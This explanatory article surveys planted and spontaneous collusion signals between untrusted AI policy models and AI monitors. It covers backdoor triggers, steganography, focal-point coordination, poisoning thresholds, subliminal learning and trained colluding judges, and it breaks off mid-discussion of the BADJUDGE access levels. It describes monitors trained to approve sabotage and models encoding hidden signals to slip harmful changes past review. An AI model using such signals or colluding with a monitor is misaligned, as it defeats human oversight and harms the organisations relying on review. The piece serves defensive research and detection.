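# Planted collusion signals between untrusted AI models and the AI monitors that check them

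## What is a planted collusion signal?

A planted collusion signal is a feature in an AI model's output that an attacker uses to get that output past an AI monitor. The attacker trains the model to include the feature and trains the monitor to pass output that contains it. The idea comes up in AI oversight, where developers use models to review other models' work because people cannot read all of it. Much of the thinking behind it comes from older research on tampered machine-learning models and hidden communication.

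A company might have an AI model, called the policy model, write changes to its payroll software. Before a change goes live, a second model, called the monitor, reads it and either approves it or flags it for an engineer. Either model may be untrusted, meaning that its operators cannot rule out that it is working against them. As Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues explain in *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), developers may still use an untrusted monitor because a weaker, trusted model can miss what a capable policy model hides.

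Collusion here means that the monitor, knowingly or because of its training, lets through an output it should have flagged. Rivera and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the monitor must recognise the misbehaviour and still report it as acceptable. Planted signals need the wider definition because a tampered monitor might approve a bad change without recognising that it is bad. Neither definition counts a plain miss as collusion, and misses can be very common. When the same researchers gave unmodified models examples of an AI sabotaging safety research, the models approved 71–79% of them because the examples were hard. The researchers therefore counted an approval as collusion only if the monitor's written reasoning had identified the sabotage.

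### Two backdoors that fit together

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, style or topic. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, which is the main reason backdoors are hard to find. For example, a backdoored spam filter could sort mail correctly for years and still deliver any message containing a phrase its maker chose. Researchers have deliberately trained backdoored language models, most famously in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments.

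A planted signal works in three steps. The policy model emits the signal, the monitor recognises it, and the monitor responds by approving. In the payroll example, the policy model writes a change that secretly diverts money and includes a small peculiarity that a human reader would overlook. The monitor has been trained to approve changes with that peculiarity, so the change goes live. Each model has a backdoor, and the signal produced by the policy model's backdoor triggers the monitor's.

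It helps to write this down. Let $y$ be a harmful output, $y+s$ the same output with the signal added, and $M$ the monitor's verdict. The attacker wants

$$M(y)=\text{flag}, \qquad M(y+s)=\text{approve}.$$

The left-hand condition protects the attacker. A monitor that satisfies it still catches harmful changes from every other source, so its record looks good and nobody has much reason to replace it. The signal and the monitor's training are also of little use without each other. If the policy model sends the signal to a monitor that lacks the matching training, the monitor reviews the change as it would any other. A monitor that has the training but never receives the signal looks like an honest reviewer.

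An attacker could get a monitor to collude without planting a signal. Rivera and colleagues trained monitors to cover for five kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from wrong answers on medical questions to a preference for measuring things in furlongs. The policy and monitor exchanged no messages, and the monitors responded to the misbehaviour itself. The trained monitors approved 94–100% of misbehaving items for four of the five kinds and 67–75% for the fifth, hidden flaws in Python code. Unmodified models approved 0–16% on most kinds. On control items, where there was nothing to cover up, the trained monitors gave the right verdict 82–100% of the time.

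So a monitor can be trained to collude selectively. But one that covers for a whole class of misbehaviour is probably easier to catch than one that colludes only when it sees a signal, because a tester can trigger the collusion by showing it a suitable example of that misbehaviour. That would be the attacker's reason for using a signal. The researchers also note that they installed the collusion deliberately, which limits what their models can show about collusion that arises naturally.

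### When nobody planted anything

Spontaneous collusion is collusion that two models arrive at without an outside party arranging it. If it uses a signal, it needs the same emission, recognition and response as planted collusion, but each has a different origin.

In the planted case, the attacker picks the signal and trains both models on it. Without an attacker, two models have to choose the same signal without discussing it. They might do this through a focal point, an option that stands out so that parties who cannot communicate both tend to choose it. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), the sender and receiver must agree on which hidden messages are possible, how to encode them and how to decode them. They can use the hidden channel immediately if their common knowledge already contains a unique answer to all three, and otherwise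 they have to infer one.

The models' reasons for acting differ too. A backdoored monitor needs no reason: it approves because training linked the signal to approval, and it need not have any goal that the approval serves. A monitor that colludes spontaneously has to get something out of it, at least in the sense that its training rewarded conduct of that sort. Motwani and colleagues give a simple account of when this happens. Suppose an agent's objective is $J=g+h$, where $g$ is its main goal (the value of an investment portfolio, say) and $h$ covers the conditions attached to it, such as not committing fraud. Compare ordinary conduct $f$, open collusion $c$ and secret collusion $sc$. If collusion helps with the main goal and only detected collusion brings a penalty, then

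$$g(sc)=g(c)>g(f), \qquad h(sc)=h(f)>h(c),$$

and $J(sc)$ comes out higher than both $J(f)$ and $J(c)$. The agents need no "intent" to deceive for this to hold; a badly specified objective is enough. A good deal rests on the assumption that secret collusion is never detected, since any real chance of a penalty lowers $h(sc)$. And the inequality only explains why two agents would gain from a hidden signal. It gives them no help in finding the same one.

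Planting a signal means altering training data, editing a model's weights or changing an instruction in the training process, and these acts can leave evidence in access logs and altered files. (How one attacker might reach both models is a separate, hard problem.) The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes several similar arguments about planted loyalties, which carry over fairly well to planted signals. An attacker who asks an AI research assistant to do the tampering leaves that request in a chat log. Defenders who learn the attacker's procedure can run it themselves and study its effects on a model. Once they identify the attacker, they can lock that person out, whereas misalignment that emerged from training may well emerge again in the next run.

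None of this is guaranteed. The essay presents its point about studying the procedure as a weak claim, about what is possible rather than likely, and a capable attacker would try to remove the evidence. But planting a signal does leave evidence to remove, whereas spontaneous collusion involves no tampered file or culprit and leaves only the records of an ordinary training run and the two models' transcripts.

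### The prisoners' problem

The standard model for this is much older than language models. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices who are about to be locked in widely separated cells and can exchange messages only through the warden's agents. The warden allows this if he can read everything, and he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged message. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they must hide the plan in messages that look harmless.

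Simmons's story was partly a ruse to get academic attention for a problem that was then classified, according to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), a survey of techniques for concealing that a message exists. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. These sensors would report some facts, such as how many missiles were there, but not others, such as where they were. Each side had to worry that the other's sensors would secretly send more information than the treaty allowed.

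Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, shows how such smuggling can work even when the warden decrypts every message. The warden holds a decryption key $d$ and believes that there is one matching encryption key. In fact there are two, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and for every message $m$

$$D_d(E_{e_1}(m)) = D_d(E_{e_2}(m)) = m.$$

The warden decrypts the text, finds the message he expected and lets it through, whichever key the sender used. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so he encrypts $m$ with each and checks which result matches the text he received. The match gives him one hidden bit, 0 for the first key and 1 for the second. The warden is right that the decrypted message contains nothing else, because the bit is carried by the sender's choice between two encrypted versions that look equally innocent to the warden.

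The prisoners agreed on something beforehand that the warden doesn't know. In the digital-signature version of the scheme, the sender secretly gives the intended receiver a number in advance, and without it an outsider faces a task as hard as breaking the signature scheme itself. Anderson and Petitcolas state the general rule that the warden should be assumed to know the method, so secrecy depends entirely on a key the prisoners have "somehow managed to share". Unlike spontaneous collusion, a planted signal relies on this kind of prior arrangement. The attacker's training supplies the shared key, even though the two models may never have exchanged a word.

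*On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) says that the prisoners' problem is considerably more manageable if they share a secret before imprisonment. It then shows that they can do without one, even if the warden alters their notes, provided they also have a second channel that the warden can read but not change. The lack of a prior meeting is therefore a serious handicap, but it does not prove safety. Two untrusted models would arguably be worse off than Craver's prisoners, because both sides must follow the same technique and the models would have to find one without agreeing on it first.

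In the prisoner analogy, the policy model is a prisoner and an honest monitor is the warden. If the monitor colludes, it becomes the second prisoner, and the warden is whatever trusted person or tool stands between the two models or reviews their exchange.

### Wardens who read and wardens who alter

A passive warden only reads the messages that pass between the prisoners, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas give historical examples of active wardens. In one, a censor who suspected a telegram changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning but broke the code, and the recipient's confusion showed that the telegram was coded. Active wardens have also forged text. In 1586 the English secret police added a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots to the chief conspirator in a plot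 against Elizabeth I. The postscript asked for the names of the six men who were to carry out the assassination, and the police got the names.

Motwani and colleagues apply the same division to AI agents. Their passive monitors observe the agents' channels, and some can inspect the agents' internal states. Their active monitors can also insert messages or modify those states.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that if two agents share a well-made code, their messages look exactly like innocent ones, so a monitor that sees only those messages cannot beat chance. The paper describes a simulated market in which, under some conditions, one AI seller used a detail in the wording of its remarks to signal to another seller whether to hold or lower its price. Rival sellers saw ordinary market talk. An AI monitor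 that read only the first seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, 20 of which contained the code. This result is weaker evidence than the argument from principle, because the monitor also answered "no" where the seller stated its intention in plain words, so it was a poor detector of any collusion.

Denamganaï instead looks for evidence in the listener's conduct, testing whether the intended partner acts on the exact wording when an uninvolved agent in the same position would not. In the payroll example, a peculiar phrase in the policy model's code does harm only if the monitor approves because of it. His market also included pairs that colluded through a shared reward while their messages stayed neutral. In those cases, there is no coded signal for his test or a reader of the messages to find.

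Simmons's prisoners expected forgeries, so they insisted on being able to tell whether a note was genuine. A simple trigger doesn't provide this protection. Anyone who learns the trigger can add it to any output, and the monitor will respond as if the policy model had added it, unless the attacker has built in a further check.

### Secret loyalties

A planted signal doesn't have to be fixed. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately instilled in a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, who might be a hostile state or an AI company executive. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their scheme, in which loyalties vary on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a narrow trigger defined by the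 attacker to the model's continuous reading of the situation. The second is how freely the model acts on it, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best for the principal.

The planted signal described above sits at the narrow end of both scales, because one fixed feature triggers one fixed response, approval. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a model slightly further along. It favours a particular politician and activates when it sees evidence that the user holds extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. The model then encourages the user to act. With everyone else it behaves as a standard assistant. The condition is still narrow, but it depends on a judgement about the user rather than a single word or string. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses the most concern about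 loyalties at the far ends of the two scales, which activate broadly or choose their own actions.

Planted and spontaneous collusion can be hard to tell apart in deployed models, because a model can behave as if it had a loyalty that nobody instilled. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended. An outsider could not have told from the answers alone whether someone had arranged it.

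In the other case, a real attacker gives the payroll company's policy model and its monitor a broad loyalty to the same principal but trains neither of them on a signal. The policy model writes a change that helps the principal, and the monitor works out whom the change helps and approves it. If the benefit isn't obvious from the code, the two models have to find their own way to mark it, just as two models scheming on their own would. The signal is then spontaneous, even though the motive was planted. An investigator who uncovered the tampering and identified the attacker would still not know what signal to look for, because the attacker never chose one.

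## What would two models have to work out if nobody had planted a signal?

The two models at the payroll company have to meet four conditions to get a bad change past the monitor with a signal that nobody planted. Both have to want the change approved, and each has to expect the other to want it too. They have to settle on the same signal. The monitor also has to recognize that signal in the code as a request to approve, not an accident of wording.

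If an attacker has trained the monitor to respond to a signal, the two models don't need a shared motive, expectations about each other or an agreement on what the signal is. The monitor only has to recognize the signal in a long file. A poorly trained backdoor might miss it or respond to something similar, but the attacker can measure how reliable the backdoor is before using it.

### Motive and mutual expectation

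The inequality from Motwani and colleagues shows when an agent gains from secret collusion, but not whether its partner has noticed the same thing. Even if both payroll models would gain from the bad change, the policy model still has to judge whether this monitor would cover for it. The monitor, on seeing something odd in the code, has to judge whether the policy model put it there on purpose, and the policy model's decision depends on how it expects the monitor to judge. Two models that have never communicated are far from having what game theorists call common knowledge, where both parties know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

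Copies of one model have less to work out, since a model that would collude has some reason to think that its copy would too. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs an episode of unintended coordination between AI agents on a wiki, reviews earlier experiments on this. Language models coordinated without a communication channel when the experimenters told them that their counterparts ran the same model, though less well once the group grew beyond a few agents. The review also includes a contrary finding, "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in writing to collude and then chose actions that weren't collusive. A transcript in which models plan to collude is therefore weak evidence that the plan would succeed.

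Wanting roughly the same thing may not be enough either. The economist Vincent Crawford and colleagues ran games in 2008 in which two people did best by making the same choice, but each of the two choices paid a different player slightly more. In the most extreme cases, a payoff difference of as little as two percent made pairs match less often than if they had chosen at random. These games had only two options, and they don't show that people ignore obvious choices whenever their interests differ a little. Still, a policy model and a monitor could easily have this problem. If an engineer later finds the signal, one kind might look like tampering by the policy model and another like negligence by the monitor, and each model would prefer the kind that implicates the other.

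Some evidence suggests that language models cope with mixed interests fairly well. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used a bargaining game in which two players separately assign each disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played one side, and the other side's moves came from recorded games with university students. Pairs of students jointly earned about 51 points, and pairs made up of the model and a student earned about 61. The model played much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player.

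But the researchers had told the model the rules and the payoffs. Nearly all experiments of this kind do the same, so players start with a motive to coordinate and the expectation that the other player wants to as well. The experiments measure only whether players can then find the same option.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave a group of students a now-famous version of this problem. They had to choose a place and time to meet a stranger in New York City, without communicating beforehand. Any choice would work if the stranger made the same one, so the usual tools of game theory give no reason to prefer one over another. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people can often coordinate if each knows the other is trying to, because both look for an option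 that stands out, called a focal point. The focal point needn't be the best meeting place, and it can differ between groups or change over time.

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested the idea in the laboratory with pure coordination games, in which the players' interests coincide and every match is equally good. They asked one group simply to answer questions such as "name a flower" or "name a year", and rewarded another group only for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. The people trying to match agreed far more often, so they weren't just reporting their own favourites.

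Researchers still disagree about how people do this. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, I guess which option you would lean towards without thinking, and choose that. According to the theory of team reasoning, each of us asks which choice would work best for the two of us if we both made it. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that compared the theories. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

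The dispute affects how a defender should try to predict a model's signal. If colluding models pick whatever they lean towards without reflection, the defender can learn a good deal by asking a copy of the model to pick something. If they reason as a team, the copy might respond differently to "pick one" and "pick what your partner will pick", so the defender has to ask the second question.

### How often would they agree?

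Researchers measure agreement with the coordination index. Suppose $n$ players each choose one option, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$. The index is

$$CI=\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which is the chance that two different players, drawn at random, made the same choice. The first player drawn chose option $j$ with probability $m_j/n$. That leaves $m_j-1$ others who chose it among the remaining $n-1$ players. Multiplying the two fractions and adding up over the options gives the formula.

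Now suppose that there are five salient signals, and that a model asked to find a partner picks them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In 100 runs that matched these proportions exactly, the index would be

$$\frac{40\cdot 39+30\cdot 29+3\,(10\cdot 9)}{100\cdot 99}=\frac{2700}{9900}\approx 0.27.$$

Over many runs, the share in which the two models agree approaches the sum of the squared probabilities, $0.16+0.09+0.01+0.01+0.01=0.28$. If they chose uniformly at random among the five options, they would agree 20% of the time.

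A defender who can run the same model does much better than that. Guessing the top two signals covers 70% of the model's choices. A signal is dangerous only when both models pick it, and the top two account for 0.25 of the 0.28 probability that the models agree, or about 89% of those cases.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy model uses signal $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that the monitor is looking for it. If they choose independently, they agree with probability

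$$A=\sum_i p_i q_i \le \max_i p_i .$$

The sum is an average of the $p_i$, weighted by the $q_i$, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. So the pair can't agree more often than a defender would succeed by guessing the policy model's most common signal. For the two models to agree 90% of the time, the policy model would have to use one signal at least 90% of the time, and a defender who sampled the model would see that signal almost at once.

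The inequality doesn't apply to a planted signal because the two models' choices aren't independent. Suppose the attacker draws one signal at random from a million candidates and trains both models on it. If the training works, the models agree every time, while a defender with two guesses has a two-in-a-million chance of finding the signal. The randomly drawn signal serves the same purpose as the key that Simmons's prisoners shared before their arrest. An attacker who picks a memorable signal instead loses part of this advantage, because memorable signals, like memorable passwords, are easier to guess.

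A low agreement rate also gives the policy model less reason to try, unless it is backdoored and so doesn't weigh the odds. Suppose getting the bad change approved is worth $G$ to the policy model, being flagged is a loss of $L$, and behaving honestly is worth zero. If the monitor goes along with probability $r$, trying is worthwhile only when $rG>(1-r)L$. With a monitor that is certainly willing, $r$ is the 28% from the example, so $G$ has to be more than about 2.6 times $L$. If the policy model thinks there is only an even chance that the monitor is willing, $r$ falls to 14% and the ratio rises to about six.

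That calculation covers a single attempt. If the models interact repeatedly and the policy model sees the monitor's earlier decisions, it might learn which features lead to favorable verdicts. The 28% would then be only a starting point, and the independence assumption would no longer hold, but the exchanges would leave a record for the defender to study.

### How well do language models match?

In the largest direct test, Aharon and colleagues evaluated more than 20 models on 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has four or five options. The instructions come in three versions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match. The researchers told the models that the partner was another language model. They ran each question 90 times, 30 under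 each of three random orderings of the options.

They report a normalised index, which is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question gives 5. The model in the worked example would score 1.4.

These results pool seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When told simply to pick an answer, the models mostly agreed with each other, while people followed their own tastes and agreed less. The gap narrowed when the task was to guess or match. The models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions.

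The individual questions are more informative than the averages. One asked players to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, meaning two of them agreed about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or about 54%. They scored slightly higher, 2.80, when they weren't asked to match. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favored Florida by a large margin. The models tended to choose whichever option was listed first, often reasoning that another language model would probably do the same. This would work if both players saw the same list, but the order varied between runs.

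When asked to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Most people wouldn't notice that, let alone expect a partner to. A human defender relying on intuition would wrongly guess 2000, but one who ran the model a few dozen times would see 1979 come up repeatedly.

Agreement rose substantially when all the players came from one model family. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to less varied output, which fits the high scores for plain picking, since similar models give similar answers whether or not they have a partner in mind. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. According to the text, people still outscored every family at guessing and matching on the Nottingham questions, but one table gives the Llama models 2.50 for matching, against 2.18 for people and 2.14 for the Qwen models. An increase within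 a family is still plausible, and it is one reason to get the monitor from a separate source.

Raising the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models did not make them clearly better at this, and in places it made them worse. The larger model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications, then often fell back on an arbitrary choice, such as the first item in the shuffled list. When told to think like a person from Nottingham and allowed to reason at length, it often picked 1978, because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year.

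A short shared hint helped the models match, which extra reasoning hadn't done. In one question, players chose between five times of the week. People trying to match mostly said Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the researchers told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74, which is about 95% agreement. A policy model and its monitor often share some background, such as the company's style guide or a description of the codebase. That could narrow their choices in the same way, though the defender can also read those documents and include them when sampling.

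These results come mainly from models that were well behind the best available by late 2026. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models were also tested, but on a smaller scale. According to the review in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, frontier models converged on focal points based on meaning even when the players had different information, and smaller models didn't. A policy model and its monitor usually have different information, so results from older models may understate how easily frontier models could coordinate.

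### From a menu to an open-ended signal

A model looking for a covert signal in a payroll change has no list of five to choose from, and the effects of this are mixed.

How often two models pick the same signal depends on how concentrated their choices are, which is hard to infer from the number of options. Two players who choose at random among five options match 20% of the time, and two who choose at random among all the features a piece of code might have would almost never match. But the people in the experiments by Mehta and colleagues could name any flower or any year, and their answers still clustered on the same few. A model that picks one signal 40% of the time and spreads the rest over thousands of others still agrees with its copy at least 16% of the time.

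A menu also specifies what kind of thing to choose. Everyone facing the question about states and provinces knows that the answer is a place. Without one, two models choosing a signal have to agree first on what kind of feature to use and then on its exact form, and they may disagree on any detail. If they agree on the kind 60% of the time and on each of five details 80% of the time, and these are independent, they agree on everything only about 20% of the time ($0.6\times 0.8^5$). Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where agents often agreed on a broad kind of hidden channel but seldom on every detail.

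The menu games also leave out secrecy, since nobody loses points for choosing Saturday night because it is obvious. A covert signal has to stand out to the partner but not to an engineer reading the same code, and it has to be rare enough in ordinary work that the monitor doesn't see it everywhere. These requirements rule out many otherwise focal options. The models' tendency to choose prime numbers suggests one way around this, because something can stand out to a model and not to a person, although it would also stand out to the defender's copy of the model.

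So the menu experiments probably overstate how often two models would agree on a usable signal, and their exact scores shouldn't apply to open-ended signals. The inequality still applies, because it doesn't depend on the number of options. It also makes open-ended signals less of a problem for the defender than they seem. Ninety runs of a model would almost certainly reveal any signal it chose 10% of the time. They would have only about a 60% chance of revealing one it chose 1% of the time, but two copies would agree on that signal only once in 10,000 attempts.

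Sampling works only if the model's answers resemble what it would do when actually colluding. A model that suspected a test could name a signal other than the one it would use. Its favourite signal might also change with the task, so a defender who sampled on payroll code would learn little about signals in a tax report and would have to sample again. Neither problem seems to rule out the method, but together they make the 70% in the worked example look optimistic.

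Sampling would be much less effective against a planted signal. A backdoored model asked to match an unseen partner would presumably favour the same answers as an untampered copy, because the attacker chose the signal at random, regardless of what is salient to the model.

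## How could one attacker reach both models, and what has been demonstrated?

A randomly chosen signal gives the attacker a large advantage, but only once both models have learned it. At the payroll company, the policy model and the monitor might be one model running under two sets of instructions, two models built on the same base model, or models from two companies that have never dealt with each other. Each arrangement gives an attacker a different way to plant the signal in both.

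### Four routes

The most efficient target is a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer first trains on a vast amount of text. The developer or its customers then adapt it through further training, called fine-tuning. If an attacker puts a backdoor in the base model and the backdoor survives fine-tuning, every model made from that base inherits it, including the monitor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note on tampering with advanced AI, describes a version of this attack in which one password removes the safeguards from any copy of a model that reads it. Copies could pass the password to one another, and some of them might be the monitors that would otherwise have reported the attack.

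An inherited implant, though, has to make the policy model emit the signal and the monitor approve it, so its effect has to change with the model's role. Forethought's password avoids this complication because every copy responds to it in the same way. None of the experiments below tested an implant that produces both behaviors.

An attacker who can't tamper with either model directly can still try data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the models' training data. If two developers collect the same web pages or buy from the same data supplier, one batch of poisoned examples could end up in both models' training data. This takes much less access but gives the attacker less control, since either developer might filter out the poisoned examples or never collect them.

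Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. If the payroll company's monitor was trained on the policy model's old outputs, a backdoor in the policy model might pass to the monitor. The attacker would then have to tamper with only one model.

The last option is to tamper with each model separately. This requires the most access. However, it works even if the two models have nothing in common, and it lets the attacker train each model for its own role.

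### Who has the access?

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats poisoned training data as the main way to tamper with a model. Outsiders can attempt this during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because developers take much of the data for that stage from the public web. The report calls this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't be sure that the poisoned text will get past the filters, that the developer will use it, or that it will have the intended effect.

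Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a usable assistant, mostly uses private data. An attacker generally needs an insider to reach it, although some companies also train on users' ratings, which outsiders can submit. An insider can also study the company's filters and write poisoned data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than text from the web. Someone with enough access could instead replace the finished model with a tampered copy.

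The report rates nation-states as the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems. It rates insiders as moderately likely and pays special attention to executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might try, but would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. The report leaves out ordinary cybercriminals, who could make more money from ransomware.

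Those ratings are judgements about tampering with one model, and fewer attackers could tamper with two. A group that can only post text online must rely on both developers collecting it. A rogue engineer could reach both models if one company makes them, but would otherwise need an accomplice at the second company. An intelligence service could plausibly recruit someone at each company.

Banerjee and Aarne's remaining group of potential attackers is misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time probably couldn't do this. If an agent did give a new policy model and its monitor a collusion signal this way, the signal would count as planted because a third party had arranged it, even though no human was involved.

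### How much poison does it take?

Poisoning shared training data used to look impractical for large models. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, and even 0.1% of a very large dataset is an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models were trained on more text, as is normal, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach each model to produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

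The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern appeared when the trigger instead made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

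A company may well pair a large policy model with a smaller, cheaper monitor. If the number of poisoned examples needed is roughly constant, one batch could affect both models. If the attacker instead had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a batch big enough for the monitor would be too small for the policy model. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, likewise found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples can backdoor a safety classifier regardless of the size of its training set.

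Adding clean data might help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a small network for reading handwritten digits learned a backdoor only after the researchers mixed clean examples into the poisoned ones. The result may not carry over to models that review code, but it is a reason not to rely on diluting poisoned data as a defence.

The 250 documents may not be enough to plant a collusion signal. Gibberish is very simple to teach. Teaching the monitor to approve whatever carries the signal may be almost as simple, but the policy model also has to learn to emit the signal alongside harmful work and nowhere else. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poison. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether it would survive commercial models' safety training, and they state that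 they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. He did this alone and without access to the company, but the attack affected only one model and didn't need a second one to respond.

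### Can a backdoor pass from one model to another?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could also spread through data that looked harmless. However, they reported that the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

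This would matter a great deal at the payroll company if its supplier had built the monitor by fine-tuning the policy model's base model on the policy model's outputs. Reading the data beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem. However, a fondness for owls is much simpler than a backdoor. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers themselves call their traits simplistic.

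*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the shared-base condition. A steering vector is a fixed push on a model's internal activity that makes it display some trait. On this account, the teacher's trait acts like a steering vector and leaves slight traces in the numbers. A student with the same internals can reproduce those traces by acquiring the same vector, which also gives it the trait. In tests on ten traits, a vector taken from one model helped most reliably in predicting that model's own text and helped less with text from a different model. Traits that the vector couldn't induce directly, such as a liking for raccoons, didn't spread through the data either.

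Later experiments suggest that the shared-base condition is more a strong tendency than a rule. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, though smaller runs with two repeats showed the same gap.

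Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust even within a family. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest with an add-on of moderate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with a starting figure of 8.9%.

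A policy model and a monitor almost always have different system prompts, since one is told to write code and the other to review it. A trait that a monitor picks up in one context may therefore never appear when it reviews code. Calling the transfer an "artifact" may still be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found some of their most reliable transfer in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could only study models with public weights.

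The most worrying result for a defender comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which adapts subliminal learning to more realistic data in ordinary language. It reports that the attack works regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences that inspect or alter the training data, and it could plant behaviour that a password switches on. A payroll model's outputs contain a lot of ordinary language, in comments and explanations of changes, so a monitor from another family might not be safe if it had trained on them.

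Even so, transfer gives the student the teacher's own trait, so a monitor that copied only the policy model's half of the scheme would emit signals instead of approving outputs that contain them. This route would produce a colluding pair only if the policy model carried both halves or the attacker prepared separate data for the monitor.

### A model and its judge

The closest experiment to a complete planted signal is in *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, for example to rank models on a leaderboard. Tong and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker tampers with both the candidate, which writes the answers, and the evaluator, which grades them.

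The candidate was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which the researchers trained to include a trigger in every answer. The evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which they trained to score answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of the evaluator's training data so that it would associate the trigger with a high score, then had it grade the candidate's answers to 80 questions.

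The attacker was given one of three levels of access to the evaluator's training. With minimal access, the attacker can write text that ends up in the training data but can't choose its score, like someone who posts on a website and waits for a developer to collect the text. With partial access, the attacker also sets the scores, as a dishonest annotator could. With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, like someone who tampers with a whole model and leaves it online for the victim to download.

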